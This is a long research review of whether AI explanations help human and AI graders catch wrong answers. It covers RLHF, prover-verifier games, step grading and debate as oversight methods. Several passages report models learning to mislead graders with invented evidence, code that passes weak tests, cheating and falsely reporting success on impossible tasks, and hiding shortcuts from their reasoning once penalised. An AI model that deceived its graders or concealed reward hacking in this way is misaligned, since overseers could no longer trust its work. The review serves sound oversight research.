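If visible evidence is what matters, an explanation should make a judge more likely to accept a wrong answer only when the judge has no decisive evidence against that answer. Chen and colleagues put such evidence on the screen in plain words, so judges could still see it whatever an explanation said about checking. In the image experiment, the evidence was in the picture, which models may misread. Explanations should therefore have more influence when there is no picture to check, and they did. For the 11 judges that also saw blank images, the average acceptance rates imply that a plain justification lowered c by about 0.61 with a blank image and 0.48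 with the real one.

The same hypothesis predicts that judges would start to accept wrong restaurants if the critical review were missing or buried in a long document. Chen and colleagues suggest testing buried errors next. But visible evidence alone does not explain why longer accounts led judges to reject correct recommendations. The reason may be an imbalance in the task. A single review could refute a wrong recommendation, whereas a right one had to meet every requirement, and the reviews did not always confirm them all. A longer account drew attention to more claims that the judge could not confirm.

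The judges' instructions could also explain the difference. Chen and colleagues told their judges that the assistant was sometimes wrong and that they should verify its claims against the evidence, so a longer explanation gave them more to verify. Cai and colleagues asked only whether the final answer was correct. If so, Cai's image judges should become stricter when told to verify every claim in an explanation, and Chen's restaurant judges should stop reacting to the explanation when told to consider only the recommendation.

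Nobody has swapped the instructions in that way, but two smaller tests suggest that wording has a limited effect. In one, Cai and colleagues asked five judges to assess correctness, agreement with the image and the quality of the explanation together. A plain justification lowered the judges' rejection of wrong answers by 8.3 points, compared with 12.8 under the usual instruction. In the other, they told ten judges to be conservative about accepting answers. With reasoning traces attached, the judges rejected 31 per cent of wrong answers, up from 24 per cent but still well below the 40 per cent they rejected without explanations. Two Gemma models accounted for two thirds of the gain. Tu and colleagues gave all their judges the same instruction, yet some became more lenient and others stricter, so wording alone cannot explain the results.

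If the effect of explanations depends on a judge's ability, they should affect a judge less when it can answer the question itself. Results within each study mostly fit this prediction. On the questions about everyday scenes, plain justifications made open-weight judges reject wrong answers less often, by 20 points on average, but the drop was no more than 4 points for the three strongest commercial judges. The Claude Opus models were also the steadiest when judging restaurants.

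However, a grader's ability does not determine whether explanations make it more lenient or stricter. Gemma 3 27B was a grader in both studies. Explanations raised its acceptance of right answers about images from 67 to 82 per cent, but longer explanations lowered its acceptance of right answers about restaurants from 63 to 42 per cent. Since the model was the same, the tasks or the instructions must account for the reversal.

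A judge's ability to solve problems can also work against it when the problems are too hard. Zhou and colleagues found that judges often worked out their own answer and compared it with the one they were grading. On hard problems, when judges rejected a right answer, their own solution contained a mistake 39 per cent of the time. This resembles what happened to the monitors that were given a wrong answer certified as correct, except that here the judge produced the wrong answer itself. On problems of medium difficulty, judges that were better at solving problems were also better at judging them. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65 per cent, even for judges with greater ability.

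The current evidence best fits a combination of these accounts. A judge's ability seems to affect how much an explanation changes its verdicts, while the task and instructions affect the direction of the change. The ability of the model that wrote the explanation also matters, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted fewer wrong answers when it saw traces from Qwen3-8B and many more when it saw traces from DeepSeek-V3.1. An experiment that varied the evidence, the instructions and the model writing the explanations for the same set of judges could measure how much each contributes.

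## What training and selection do to explanations

Premise 4 is that good explanations still correlate with correct answers after developers train models, or select their answers, to win a grader's approval. An invented example shows how selection alone can remove this correlation.

A grader accepts 80 per cent of right answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones. When the grader rejects an answer, the model keeps the answer but rewrites the explanation, and the grader judges it afresh. If a is the chance that one draft passes, the chance that at least one of n drafts passes is 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ. The last column assumes 90 per cent of the model's answers are right.

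| Drafts allowed | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio of an acceptance | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% | 2 | 94.7% |
| 2 | 96% | 64% | 1.5 | 93.1% |
| 3 | 99% | 78% | 1.27 | 91.9% |
| 5 | almost 100% | 92% | 1.08 | 90.7% |

With five drafts, an acceptance predicts correctness barely better than the base rate does. A final rejection becomes very strong evidence of an error, with the likelihood ratio rising from 3 to 243, but the grader would reject only about 8 answers in 1,000.

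The example assumes that verdicts on successive drafts are independent and that the grader keeps the same standards and has no information about earlier drafts. Assuming independence probably exaggerates the harm. If 40 per cent of wrong answers fooled the grader every time and the other 60 per cent never did, redrafting would change nothing. The harm also depends on the model keeping a wrong answer when it redrafts. If every draft were a new attempt with a 90 per cent chance of being right, 94.7 per cent of accepted answers would be right however many drafts the model wrote.

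Reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce answers that score above average, applies similar pressure, and its effects carry over to new questions. If some of a model's answers to a question are right and the grader usually scores them higher, the model becomes more accurate. If all of them are wrong, the grader can only reward the more convincing errors, and the model learns to write more like them. Premise 4 depends on which effect is larger.

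### Training on human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured both effects with human graders in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually starts with people's verdicts on a model's answers. Developers train a second model to imitate those verdicts, then train the first to get high scores from it.

In one task, a model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could consult the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model of the same size wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one and could run it. In a pilot, such students typically wrote two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the programming model for passing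 the two simplest tests for each problem.

Training hardly changed how often the models were right, but it changed people's verdicts:

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted | Verdicts that were mistaken | Change in overall acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Passages, general user preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
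| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

In the first row, readers ended up doing worse than chance. If the share of right answers stayed constant, the last two columns imply that accepted wrong answers grew by 8 to 14 per cent of all outputs, while accepted right answers changed by between −5 and +1 per cent. Nearly all the extra approval therefore went to wrong answers. In the experiments without training, explanations mostly raised acceptance of right and wrong answers together, whereas in these experiments people became worse at telling them apart.

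Before training, the passage model often argued for a wrong answer clumsily, such as by defending option A and then concluding B. Afterwards it argued consistently, and its invented evidence was more convincing. One reader accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. After training, the programming model wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions, so students had to rely on their tests. Its wrong programs often passed all of them. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test a student wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3 per cent of the full set but failed the student's first test. Students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become lazier.

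Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their answers were correct. These models became more accurate, and people accepted their wrong answers far less often. The damage therefore came from rewarding an imperfect stand-in for correctness, not from reinforcement learning itself. The size of the effect today is uncertain because the models were small, the time limits were short, and rewarding a program for passing two easy tests makes the gap between approval and correctness unusually wide.

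In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) extend the worry to AI systems that do safety research. They argue that when training rewards human approval, the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Later experiments correct many mistakes in science, but a mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone notices the error. They don't test this argument experimentally, and they acknowledge that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. They cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29 per cent of the time.

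### A score for justifications

To find out whether standard training makes errors harder to catch, Zhu and colleagues defined a score called balanced verifiability. A grader first judges a bare answer, and then a grader judges the answer with its justification. The answer may be right or wrong, and the first verdict may be correct or mistaken, which gives four cells. For each cell, the researchers calculate the share of answers judged correctly with the justification. The score is the average of these shares:

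balanced verifiability = (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP) / 4

False positives (FP) are wrong answers the grader first accepted, and true negatives (TN) are wrong answers it first rejected. False negatives (FN) are right answers it first rejected, and true positives (TP) are right answers it first accepted. A grader that accepts everything scores 0.5, regardless of the model's accuracy. Like balanced accuracy, the score depends on both the grader's skill and its leniency.

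The graders were three small commercial models. They could reason briefly before judging a bare answer but had to judge a justified one immediately, so the two conditions differed in more than the presence of a justification. Zhu and colleagues chose this setup because its verdicts best matched those of 19 undergraduates who passed a screening test. Each student judged eight competition-mathematics answers with justifications and eight without, and could not use paper or a calculator.

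The students were right 83.6 per cent of the time without justifications and 80.9 per cent with them. The difference is about four verdicts out of roughly 150 in each condition, so it could easily be chance. Justifications helped the AI graders much more when the graders had to answer at once, raising their accuracy from 55.0 to 84.8 per cent. But when the graders could reason briefly first, they reached 85.0 per cent without justifications. The justifications seem to have mainly replaced reasoning that a capable grader could do itself.

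### What the score shows about training

Zhu and colleagues scored two open models, Tulu 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, on four sets of questions at four stages of training. The models first learn from general text, then learn to imitate example answers, then learn from pairs of answers with one marked as better (preference training). A final stage produces the released version.

Accuracy rose sharply, for example from 32 to 88 per cent for Tulu on school-level word problems. In the paper's tables, the verifiability score also rose from the first stage to the last in all eight combinations of model and question set, by 0.05 to 0.13, although the paper describes it as stagnant. That description better fits the period after the imitation stage, when the score changed by between −0.02 and +0.05.

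A score can stay nearly flat while its parts change in opposite directions. The table compares the shares judged correctly before and after preference training. The averages in the last column are calculated from the paper's results.

| Answer | Verdict on the bare answer | Tulu, word problems | Average of all eight combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepted | 0.717 → 0.602 | 0.55 → 0.52 |
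| Wrong | Rejected | 0.872 → 0.824 | 0.90 → 0.86 |
| Right | Rejected | 0.872 → 0.889 | 0.51 → 0.63 |
| Right | Accepted | 0.955 → 0.977 | 0.88 → 0.89 |
| Balanced verifiability | | 0.854 → 0.823 | 0.71 → 0.73 |

After models went through preference training, graders caught fewer of their wrong answers and recognised more of their right ones. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this training removes cues to error by making every answer more fluent. In signal detection terms, much of the change looks like greater leniency, with graders readier to accept any answer, right or wrong. If so, stricter grading could recover some of the lost ability to catch errors.

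The fall from 0.717 to 0.602 is weak evidence by itself. The paper gives the same measurement for the released Tulu model on the same benchmark as 0.656, 0.506 and 0.424 in three different tables, a wider spread than the fall. The more reliable result is for wrong answers that graders had rejected before seeing a justification. In all eight combinations, graders who then saw the justification still rejected a smaller share of these answers when the model had been through preference training.

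### Whether stronger models' errors are simply harder

More accurate models also tended to have lower verifiability scores. On the word problems, OLMo 2 7B was right 75 per cent of the time and scored 0.760, while DeepSeek-V3 was right 96 per cent of the time and scored 0.569. Most of the gap came from wrong answers. Of the wrong answers that graders rejected without seeing a justification, they still rejected 72 per cent after reading OLMo's justifications, but only 26 per cent after reading DeepSeek's.

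Stronger models may write more persuasive justifications, but they also make mistakes on different questions. A model that is right 96 per cent of the time gets mostly hard questions wrong, and a grader might misjudge answers to those regardless of who wrote the justification. Errors in the answer key also matter more for strong models. If the key is wrong and the model is right, a grader who accepts the answer counts as fooled, and such cases make up a larger share of a strong model's few supposed mistakes.

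Separating answers by the grader's first verdict only partly controls for difficulty. On a hard question, the first rejection may have been a lucky guess, and the grader could reverse it without being persuaded by anything. The study also has very little data on the strongest models' errors. It sampled 200 questions per benchmark, so a model with 98 per cent accuracy would get about four wrong, and those few answers determine half of its score.

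Llama 4 Maverick is an exception. It answered 90 per cent of the competition problems correctly and had the highest verifiability score of the seven models on that benchmark, 0.833. A model can therefore be highly accurate and still make errors that graders can catch, at least on one set of questions.

In their passage experiment, Wen and colleagues measured how often people accepted wrong answers, using only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Each question had two options, so both versions of the model argued for the same wrong answer. People accepted it more often from the trained version, and question difficulty cannot explain that increase. A similar test of newer models would have weak and strong models justify identical wrong answers.

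Selection after training had less consistent effects. Zhu and colleagues picked one response from five by length, number of steps or several measures of the model's confidence. Choosing the response the model rated most likely to be true raised accuracy in all six combinations of model and benchmark, but changes in the verifiability score ranged from −0.050 to +0.060. None of these methods selected for a grader's approval, so they do not test the redrafting example directly.

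### Rewriting justifications to expose errors

The same researchers also rewrote justifications while keeping the answers fixed. Numbered steps, more formal wording and simpler language each lowered every model's scores on the word problems and had small, mixed effects on competition mathematics. Making only the least confident responses sound uncertain did not work well either. In most settings, it was best to make every response sound uncertain or none, because the models' confidence did not identify their errors well enough.

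Two methods that added information did help. In "reflect-and-rephrase", a model compares a response with other responses to the same question, notes where they disagree, and rewrites the justification to mark doubtful steps. In "oracle-rephrase", a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checks each claim, and the rewritten justification has a note beside each one the stronger model found false or could not verify.

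| Method and questions | Llama 3.1 8B | Tulu 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflect-and-rephrase, competition mathematics | +0.040 | +0.024 | +0.061 |
| Reflect-and-rephrase, word problems | +0.027 | +0.048 | +0.083 |
| Oracle-rephrase, general knowledge | +0.086 | +0.066 | +0.045 |
| Oracle-rephrase, common misconceptions | +0.069 | +0.038 | +0.026 |

Most of these gains came from wrong answers. On general-knowledge questions, for instance, graders caught 51 per cent of Llama's initially accepted wrong answers with oracle-rephrase, up from 29 per cent. But the notes gave graders a stronger model's opinion of each claim, so part of the gain came from having a second checker. Reflect-and-rephrase needs no stronger model, but it did not reliably help with factual questions and lowered Tulu's score on common misconceptions by 0.069. Several responses can repeat the same false belief,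 in which case comparing them does not reveal the error.

### Training a model to be checkable

Developers can also train models to write explanations that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model, the prover, to write mathematics solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, could assess.

Researchers first rewarded a prover only for right answers to school-level problems. It became accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became almost unreadable. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution judged them more slowly and less accurately than solutions from before this training.

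The alternative works in rounds. The verifier first learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using an equal mix of solutions from earlier provers. The prover is then assigned a "helpful" or "sneaky" role. A helpful prover gets the highest reward for right solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky prover for wrong solutions that do. To calculate the reward, the researchers subtract the batch's average verifier score from the solution's score. If the result is zero or less, the reward is −1. If the result is positive, the prover receives it as the reward when the solution's correctness fits the role, and receives minus that amount when it doesn't.

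Suppose the verifier scores four helpful solutions 2, 1, 0 and −3, which average 0. If the first is right and the second wrong, they earn +2 and −1. The other two earn −1 whether or not they are right. A reward based only on the verifier's score would have given the convincing but wrong second solution +1, and checking it against the correct answer prevents this. The sneaky solutions then go into the verifier's training data for the next round, and it learns to give them low scores.

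The researchers also attacked the verifiers by rewarding a prover for approval alone, and counted an attack as successful if the prover's accuracy fell below 20 per cent. Verifiers with about a thousandth of the prover's training compute remained vulnerable until the fifth and last round. Verifiers ten times larger resisted every attack after the first round. How closely approval tracks correctness therefore depends on the grader's ability and on whether it has trained against attempts to fool it.

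Over successive rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as those from before training, but it was less accurate than the prover trained only for right answers, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". Contractors also became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, although that result comes from a pilot the researchers call potentially flawed. The method needs problems with known answers, and the researchers tested it only on school-level mathematics.

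They suggest that a model could avoid the tax by keeping its reasoning separate from the proof it shows to others. Yegon Kim and Juho Lee address the problem in a 2026 paper on "decoupled" prover-verifier games, which Zhu and colleagues cite.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, looked for a similar trade-off in 12 existing open models. They gave weak models progressively longer openings of a stronger model's reasoning trace and recorded how often the weak models then solved the problem. The trace's transfer utility is this success rate averaged over all opening lengths. They used only problems that all 12 models had solved, so differences in which problems each model could solve do not affect the comparison.

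GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model but ranked eleventh for transfer utility. The paper reports a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility. Across whole models, the ranks in its main table imply a weaker correlation of about −0.17, which could easily arise by chance with 12 models. Kimi K2 Thinking, one of the four most accurate models, ranked first for transfer utility, and DeepSeek-R1 ranked third.

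Transfer utility predicted how well weak AI graders could check mathematics. When models' traces scored higher, a larger share of the traces that graders flagged were wrong. The correlation was 0.90 for planted errors and 0.87 for natural ones, though the second figure fell to 0.48 after controlling for length. On graduate-level science questions, no positive correlation remained after the same control, perhaps because the graders lacked the facts needed to check the traces. Roytburg and colleagues also scored the traces with three reward models of the kind developers use in training. These scores were almost unrelated to transfer utility, so training on them would do little to reward a model for writing traces that a weaker grader can follow.

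### Rewards that ignore the reasoning

Many developers reward reasoning models for correct final answers and leave the trace unscored. This removes the incentive to persuade a grader, but also any incentive to write clearly. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, analyse the result mathematically. (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is training on answers that a program can check.) They define language drift as the average divergence between how people would respond to a prompt and how the model responds:

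drift(model) = average over prompts of D_KL(human responses ‖ model responses)

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when the two distributions match and grows as the model gives less probability to text that people would write. A response here includes the reasoning and the answer.

The paper's first theorem is that rewarding only the answer doesn't limit how far a model can drift. The expected reward is the total probability of reaching the right answer by any trace, so clear reasoning and gibberish get the same reward if they lead to the same answer. Training a model to imitate fixed examples does set a limit, because a model that drifts too far from the examples imitates them badly. In one example, a small model trained only on answers confused the price of a dog with the price of grooming it, although the problem never gave a price for the dog. A grader reading that trace could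 misunderstand what the model had calculated.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on drift limits the reward a model can earn, and suggest that keeping reasoning readable may therefore reduce performance. The theorem does not establish this, because drift includes the answers as well as the reasoning. A model whose reasoning stays perfectly readable still drifts if it becomes surer of the right answer than people are. Sullivan and Koller reply that on problems people cannot solve, human-like traces mostly lead to wrong answers, so a model that reached right answers from them would have changed what the words mean. But a model could instead write clear and correct reasoning that people rarely produce. The drift in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of a practical trade-off between readability and performance, because human readers judged the solutions.

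### Penalties on the reasoning itself

Developers might instead try to improve reasoning by penalising undesirable statements in it. Google reported in October 2026 that it had done this by accident in one training run. According to *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), a penalty for reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task as intended, had also applied to the model's written reasoning.

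Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives figures from a small run that was not part of any production model. Over the run, terms associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26 per cent more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

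If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, then every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11 to 46. A grader who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in mentions. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

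## Tasks and checks that make explanations more informative

In several of the experiments above, graders did better when they had something to check, such as a source or a quotation. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that an explanation helps someone decide whether to accept an AI's answer only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer, and that verifying has to take less effort than solving the problem from scratch.

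Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. An AI answers that there is a way through and draws it. Anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than searching for a path. If the line crosses a wall, the grader learns only that this path fails, because the maze may still have another. The drawing would help little if the question were which of three exits is nearest. Fok and Weld expect that drawing the shortest path to every exit would help, but a grader would still have to trust that each path was the shortest.

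The saving is easy to calculate. Suppose that solving a problem takes s minutes, checking the AI's answer takes v minutes, and a share p of its answers are right. A grader who checks first, and solves the problem only when the check fails, needs on average

v + (1 − p) × s

minutes. This is less than s whenever v is less than p × s. If solving takes ten minutes and the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, a two-minute check brings the average down to four minutes. If the AI is right only 20 per cent of the time, the same check saves nothing. The formula assumes that the check never errs and that the grader could solve the problem, which is often untrue of the people who most need help.

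Fok and Weld reviewed published experiments on 29 tasks, looking for cases where a person and an AI together did better than either alone. They found this in all five tasks where the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. They found it in three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw just the AI's answer and its confidence. These counts may overstate the difference between the two groups, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results had come out, and because in one of the five tasks, from Anthropic's 2022 experiment, people may have gained partly by answering the questions they knew and copying the model on the rest.

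### What a grader can check in four tasks

Each step of a short proof makes a claim that a reader can test separately. Wang and colleagues give an example from an olympiad problem, in which one model's proof included the claim that, apart from r = 1, every solution of rᵏ + rᵏ⁻¹ + … + r − k = 0 has an absolute value below 1. For k = 2 the equation is r² + r − 2 = 0, and its solutions are 1 and −2, so the claim is false. The proof had ruled out only other solutions with an absolute value of exactly 1, and its next part needed the false claim. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that the rest of a proof can be locally valid despite one wrong assertion, which makes the error hard to notice. Omissions are even harder to find, because a missing case has no line to check. A proof can also establish something other than what the question asked,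 so the method in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) checks for this before examining any steps.

When an explanation relies on a fact the model recalled from memory, a reader may have to look it up to find an error. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. The model recalls the launch year as 1992 and subtracts to get 33. A reader can check the subtraction from the text, but not the launch year, which was actually 1990. The paper's system therefore sends factual claims to a web search and inferences to a logic solver. If the search finds conflicting sources or none, the system flags the claim as an error and leaves the decision to the user.

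Suppose a model reads 40 sales in March and 55 in April from a bar chart and concludes that sales rose by 15. Most people can check the two readings at a glance, and they can check the subtraction without the chart. Only a trained reader could check a model's reading of a lung scan. Fok and Weld note that an explanation can expose a gross error, such as a cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung, but they think most wrong answers come with credible reasons. The explanation would not expose a misreading that the grader cannot recognise, or a second shadow on the scan that the model never mentioned.

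**A forecast.** A model might give a borrower a 70 per cent chance of repaying a loan, citing income, debts and past defaults. A grader can check these facts against the records, but not whether the model weighted them correctly or left out something important. Whether the borrower repays doesn't show this either. Fok and Weld imagine two borrowers with identical applications, one of whom repays while the other defaults, so the same forecast would be right about one and wrong about the other. A record of many past forecasts is better evidence, because it can show whether the model's probabilities are calibrated.

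The four premises therefore fare differently on each task:

| Premise | Short proof | Recalled fact | Image reading | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Whoever can explain a method can carry it out | Hardly needed, because the steps are on the page | Hardly needed, because there is little method | Doubtful: a model can list the signs of a disease and fail to see them | Doubtful: a model can list the relevant factors and weigh them badly |
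| 2. A sound argument goes with a right answer | True by definition if the proof is complete | Only if the recalled fact is true | Only if the observations are true and complete | Only on average |
| 3. Graders can tell sound from plausible | Yes, given enough expertise and time | Only with a source | Only if they can read the image | For the cited facts, but not for their weights |
| 4. The links survive training for approval | If the grader checks every step | If the grader consults sources | If the grader looks at the image and can read it | If the reward depends on outcomes |

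The last row follows from the training rule and is not an experimental result. Fok and Weld add that for a single decision, whether an explanation is faithful matters little. A justification that a model invents afterwards is good enough if the reader can use it to verify the answer.

### Grading step by step

The most direct way to use the steps of an explanation is to grade each one. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. They trained a grading model to predict these labels. The model's score for a whole solution is the product of the probabilities it gives that each step is correct. Ten steps at 98 per cent each give a score of about 82 per cent, and changing one of those steps to 50 per cent lowers the score to about 42 per cent.

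The researchers used this model to pick the best of 100 solutions to each of 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams. Its picks were right 72.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.8 per cent for a grader trained only on whether final answers were right and 61.3 per cent for taking the most common answer. The two graders were trained on different solutions, but step-by-step training also gave better results in a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both.

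Human labels for steps are reliable but expensive, as *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, so recent work mostly relies on prompting existing models. One prompt in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) tells the grader to pretend not to know much mathematics. The grader must quote a few sentences, check them, and repeat this to the end of the proof without filling any gaps itself.

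Good models still miss many errors. Wang and colleagues tested graders on the 200 solutions in the Hard2Verify benchmark, in which people had marked about 780 faulty steps. Their score combines the share of faulty steps caught with the share of sound steps passed. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 out of 100 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7. About 82 per cent of the steps that Opus flagged were faulty, but it missed more than a third of the faulty steps. The combined findings of three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120B beat Opus and two other commercial models by up to 12 points, at 8 to 16 per cent of Opus's cost.

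Stricter checking also rejects sound work. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) compared two procedures on 21 research-level proofs that experts had already judged. A model that read each proof as a whole caught 8 of the 10 flawed ones. The stricter procedure required the model to expand every step into a more detailed derivation and support each outside result with a proof or a citation, and it accepted a proof only if every step passed. It accepted none of the flawed proofs but failed to verify 3 of the 11 valid ones. One of these relied on a convention that specialists take for granted but the model did not know. Because the test included only ten flawed proofs, the stricter procedure could still miss as many as one in four in the long run.

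A grader can also reject a flawed proof for the wrong reason, so *FaithSieve* (2026) separately measures how often a system finds the first faulty step. This measure matters most when nearly all the proofs are flawed. In *Pseudo-Formalization*, 13 of the 16 research proofs had errors, so a grader that rejected all 16 without reading them would be right 81 per cent of the time.

Step grading does not remove the problem with premise 4 if the grader is itself a trained model. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on such a grader's scores can learn to exploit the grader's quirks without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes trained graders, which predict whether a step is right, from programs, which can test it. But programs can test only what someone has specified exactly, such as whether a step returns the right type of object.

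### Applying the method to new cases

A grader can ask a model to state its method and then apply it to cases with known answers. Adding a few such cases to a correct definition helped only modestly in the potemkin experiments, and short tests are weak evidence. A model that misapplies its method one time in five still has about a one-in-three chance of getting five cases right in a row. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 10 per cent, a grader would need 29 correct answers in a row. Finding the cases takes the most work. For scans, they would be images with confirmed diagnoses, and for forecasts, past events that the model could not have read about.

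This check takes the least work when the explanation makes a general claim, because a single counterexample refutes the claim. Trying k = 2 was enough to refute the false claim about the equation above. Passing the check is weaker evidence, since a claim that holds for small values of k may fail for larger ones. A model that applies its method well may also have reached the answer under review in some other way.

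### Comparing independent solutions

Agreement between several attempts at a problem is evidence that their shared answer is right, regardless of the quality of the explanations. Suppose three models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80 per cent of the time. The majority answer will be right 89.6 per cent of the time if their errors are independent, but only 80 per cent of the time if they always make the same mistakes, because their agreement then adds no evidence beyond a single model's answer.

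Lightman and colleagues' results suggest that voting works better on easier questions. On calculus exam questions, the most common of 100 answers was right 80.0 per cent of the time, compared with 86.7 per cent for the step-by-step grader's choice. On harder competition problems, the figures were 32.8 and 53.2 per cent. When a model tends to give a particular wrong answer, further attempts mostly repeat it.

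Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI systems' errors may be more closely related than people's, because the systems share weights, training data and training methods. The gain from using three copies of gpt-oss-120B shows that copies of one model do not always miss the same faulty steps. But every copy may have learned a false date from the same text, so all of them could miss it. Comparing solutions also multiplies the compute needed by the number of attempts, and it is hard to do for proofs, since two correct proofs of a theorem may have nothing in common.

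### Two models arguing before a judge

In AI debate, the judge can be weaker than the models because an opponent as capable as the answering model does much of the checking. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that debate favours the truth only if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

In one test of debate, judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they could not read. The debaters, mostly members of a university debating team, had read the story and could show the judge short verified quotations. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes similar experiments with language models as debaters and advisers.

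| Experiment | Judges | Debate | Single adviser | No help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 84% | 74% | not tested |
| Khan and colleagues | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | 76% | 54% | 48% |

When Michael and colleagues replaced the human debaters with GPT-4, the advantage of debate disappeared. When Khan and colleagues selected more persuasive arguments, their AI judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser, who could argue more persuasively for the wrong answer with no one to object.

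The judges in these experiments did not have the story, so debate may have helped mainly by supplying quotations. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, and debate beat the single adviser on all of them. But when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. They acknowledge that the single adviser was easy to beat because it was wrong half the time.

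*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a fairer comparison on programming problems and visual puzzles. The adviser argued for its own answer, and the debate version added a critic free to agree or disagree. In three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points. These judges endorsed 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers and rejected right ones about as often as they did without the critic. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference.

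Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. When gpt-oss-20B judged without a critic, it worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts. With a critic, it did so in only 16 to 31 per cent, and otherwise tended to summarise the critique. Five pairings are too few to establish the pattern, but it fits Fok and Weld's rule, since a critic that names an input on which a program fails gives the judge something much quicker to check than the whole program. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, so a grader can skip the rebuttals and use only one extra response.

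Results with human judges are encouraging but uncertain. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about unfamiliar science and technology, and arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while questioning a single adviser left it about the same (51.3 per cent before and 48.8 after). But guessing at random after the debate would also have raised accuracy, to 50 per cent. The 57.6 per cent represents 53 right answers from 92 people, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 47 to 68 per cent. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by their confidence, gave 65.3 per cent. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy.

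Results for AI judges in the same study were mixed. With no planted beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though that fall could be due to chance. The small model Gemma-3-4B dropped from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Carro and colleagues also formed panels of seven AI judges and planted false beliefs in three or four judges on each panel. Discussion raised the accuracy of panels drawn from five different models from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent, but did not help panels of copies of one model.

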